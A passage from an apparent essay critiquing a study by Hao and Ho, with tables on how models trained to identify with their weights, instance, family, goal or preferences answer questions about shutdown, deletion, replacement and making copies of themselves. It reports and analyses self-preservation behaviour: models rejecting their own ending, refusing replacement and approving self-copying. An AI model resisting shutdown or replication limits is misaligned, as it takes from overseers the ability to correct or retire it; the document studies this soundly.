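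Hao and Ho then told each version that an operator wanted to end one of the five things and leave the rest unchanged, and asked whether it approved. They report that training made models more likely to reject the change that would end their trained self, by 8 percentage points for goal, 24 for preferences, 27 for family, 45 for weights and 52 for instance.

Hao and Ho describe these as rises over the untrained models, but that can't be right. According to their own model-by-model results, untrained models already rejected a change to their preferences 97% of the time, which leaves no room for a rise of 24 points. Averaging those results across the five models gives the following rejection rates:

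| What the operator wants to end | Untrained models | Models trained to identify with it | Models trained to identify with something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Instance | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

The reported rises are close to the differences between the last two columns, so a model trained to identify with something defends it more than models trained to identify with something else. Compared with untrained models, though, the training increased resistance only for weights, instance and family. That comparison is also unreliable, because one untrained model, gpt-oss-120b, refused to answer most of these questions.

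Hao and Ho changed what counted as ending, but their training examples included no claim that ending was bad, so the models' resistance to it presumably came from earlier training.

### Being replaced by an identical deployment

Hao and Ho also told the models about another deployment, running separately with the same weights, memories, goal and preferences, and asked whether it was "you" or a different individual. They then asked whether the model would approve of being shut down and replaced, either by that deployment or by an unrelated one. Another question was about an operator's proposal to make an extra copy of the model that nobody needed.

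| Trained self | Calls the identical deployment "me" | Approves an identical replacement | Approves an unrelated replacement | Approves an extra copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

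The answers about "me" are not very surprising, because Hao and Ho had taught the weights versions that anything with the same weights is them, and the instance versions that any other process is someone else. The family versions scored lower mainly because they tended to answer that both deployments belonged to one lineage, which Hao and Ho counted as a "no".

The answers about replacement are more interesting because the training examples never mentioned approving or refusing anything. The weights versions usually refused to let an operator delete every copy of their weights, but usually agreed to be shut down if the same weights would keep running elsewhere. The instance versions refused in both cases, since their own process would end either way.

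Individual models differed widely from these averages. Among untrained models, approval of an identical replacement ranged from 0% for gpt-oss-120b to 100% for Gemma-4-31B-it. Hao and Ho also conclude that models whose trained self can exist in many places come to prefer making copies of themselves. Four of the five models did, but Gemma's approval of an extra copy fell from 69% to 12% or less, whichever of those selves it had learned.

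When a copy existed alongside the one who was answering, untrained models almost never called the copy "me", and most people likewise identified only with the original. Hao and Ho didn't ask about a fork like Mara's, in which two equal successors replace the one who answers, so we don't know whether models would answer "both" as often as people do.

All these answers are also choices in imaginary scenarios. The models had no tools and couldn't copy or protect anything, and Hao and Ho acknowledge that approving a proposal to make copies is different from trying to make them. In another scenario, a model decides how to configure its successor. Versions trained on family, goal or preferences chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves between 43% and 48% of the time, compared with 4% for untrained models. The scenario left this decision to the model, so Hao and Ho overstate the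 result when they describe it as going against the operator's instruction.

With AI models, at least, researchers could compare a model's statements with its behavior. They could run two instances and give them something that only one could use. If an instance called the other one "me" and then competed with it, we would know that its statements about "I" are a poor guide to its first-person preferences.

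### A meaning that someone chose

Suppose the assistant's principal is an AI model that asks it to "keep me running". Two instances of the model are running on separate servers, and the assistant can pay for only one. If the model's developer trained it to identify with its weights, keeping either instance satisfies the request, but if the developer trained it to identify with its instance, the assistant can satisfy only one of the two. The assistant may be able to find out which the developer did by reading the training examples.

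In that sense, the AI's "I" could have a more settled meaning than Mara's, but a developer would have chosen that meaning, perhaps for its own convenience. For example, a company that wants to retire old models without objections could train them to identify with their family, and then truthfully say that they had agreed. In Hao and Ho's results, models trained this way rejected the deletion of their weights only 5% of the time, compared with 53% for models without that training.

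That doesn't make the agreement worthless, since people also learn much of how they think about themselves from others. Hao and Ho point out that even if a developer left the question out of training, the model would still form some idea of what "I" covers from its training data and everything else the developer teaches it.

A developer can also change what the model means by "me" after the model has made a request. Suppose the model identifies with its instance when it asks the assistant to keep it running. The next day, its developer retrains it to identify with its family. The assistant could shut down that instance and still satisfy "keep me running" as the retrained model understands it, because other models in the family are still running. But the assistant would not have done what the model originally asked.
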